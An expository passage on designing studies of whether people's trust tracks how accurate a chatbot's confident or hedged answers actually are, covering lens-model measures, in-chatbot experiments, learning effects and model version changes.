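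Even if a study samples answers at random, participants may not read them as they would in real life. Someone who has just found a lump is in a different state from someone judging single sentences in a survey. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses judging written cases with nurses judging simulated patients. G was lower with the simulated patients, meaning that the nurses' use of vital signs and symptoms agreed less well with what those signs indicated. People may similarly be worse at using a chatbot's tone as a cue in a real conversation than on a questionnaire. The team could repeat the experiment inside a chatbot, where people ask their own questions and the tone of each reply is assigned at random. The team would have less control because it couldn't check the claims beforehand, and it should keep to questions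 where a mistaken belief does no harm before it is corrected.

Readers may also come to rely less on tone during the experiment, because the wording is assigned at random and tone therefore doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. The team can prevent most of this by withholding the answers until the end and giving each person only a few dozen claims. It can then check whether the effect of tone is smaller for the last claims than for the first.

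Adaptation is also worth measuring outside the study. Scholten and colleagues point out that the lens model equation is poorly suited to this because it assigns a person one set of weights for the whole period. They fit a model in which people become more sensitive to the cues' validity with experience, and note that beginners tend to follow the most noticeable cues. A simpler approach is to repeat the experiment with the same users every few months and see whether the 16 points shrink.

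The chatbot will change as well, perhaps before the doctors have finished checking. The team should save the answers and record the exact version that produced them, then measure validity again on fresh questions with each release. Suppose the next version's confident answers are right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 74%, while readers still expect 78% and 62%. The gap in accuracy is now 16 points, the same as the gap in readers' trust, so the mismatch has disappeared without any reader changing her mind. But readers now trust both kinds of answer 12 points too little.
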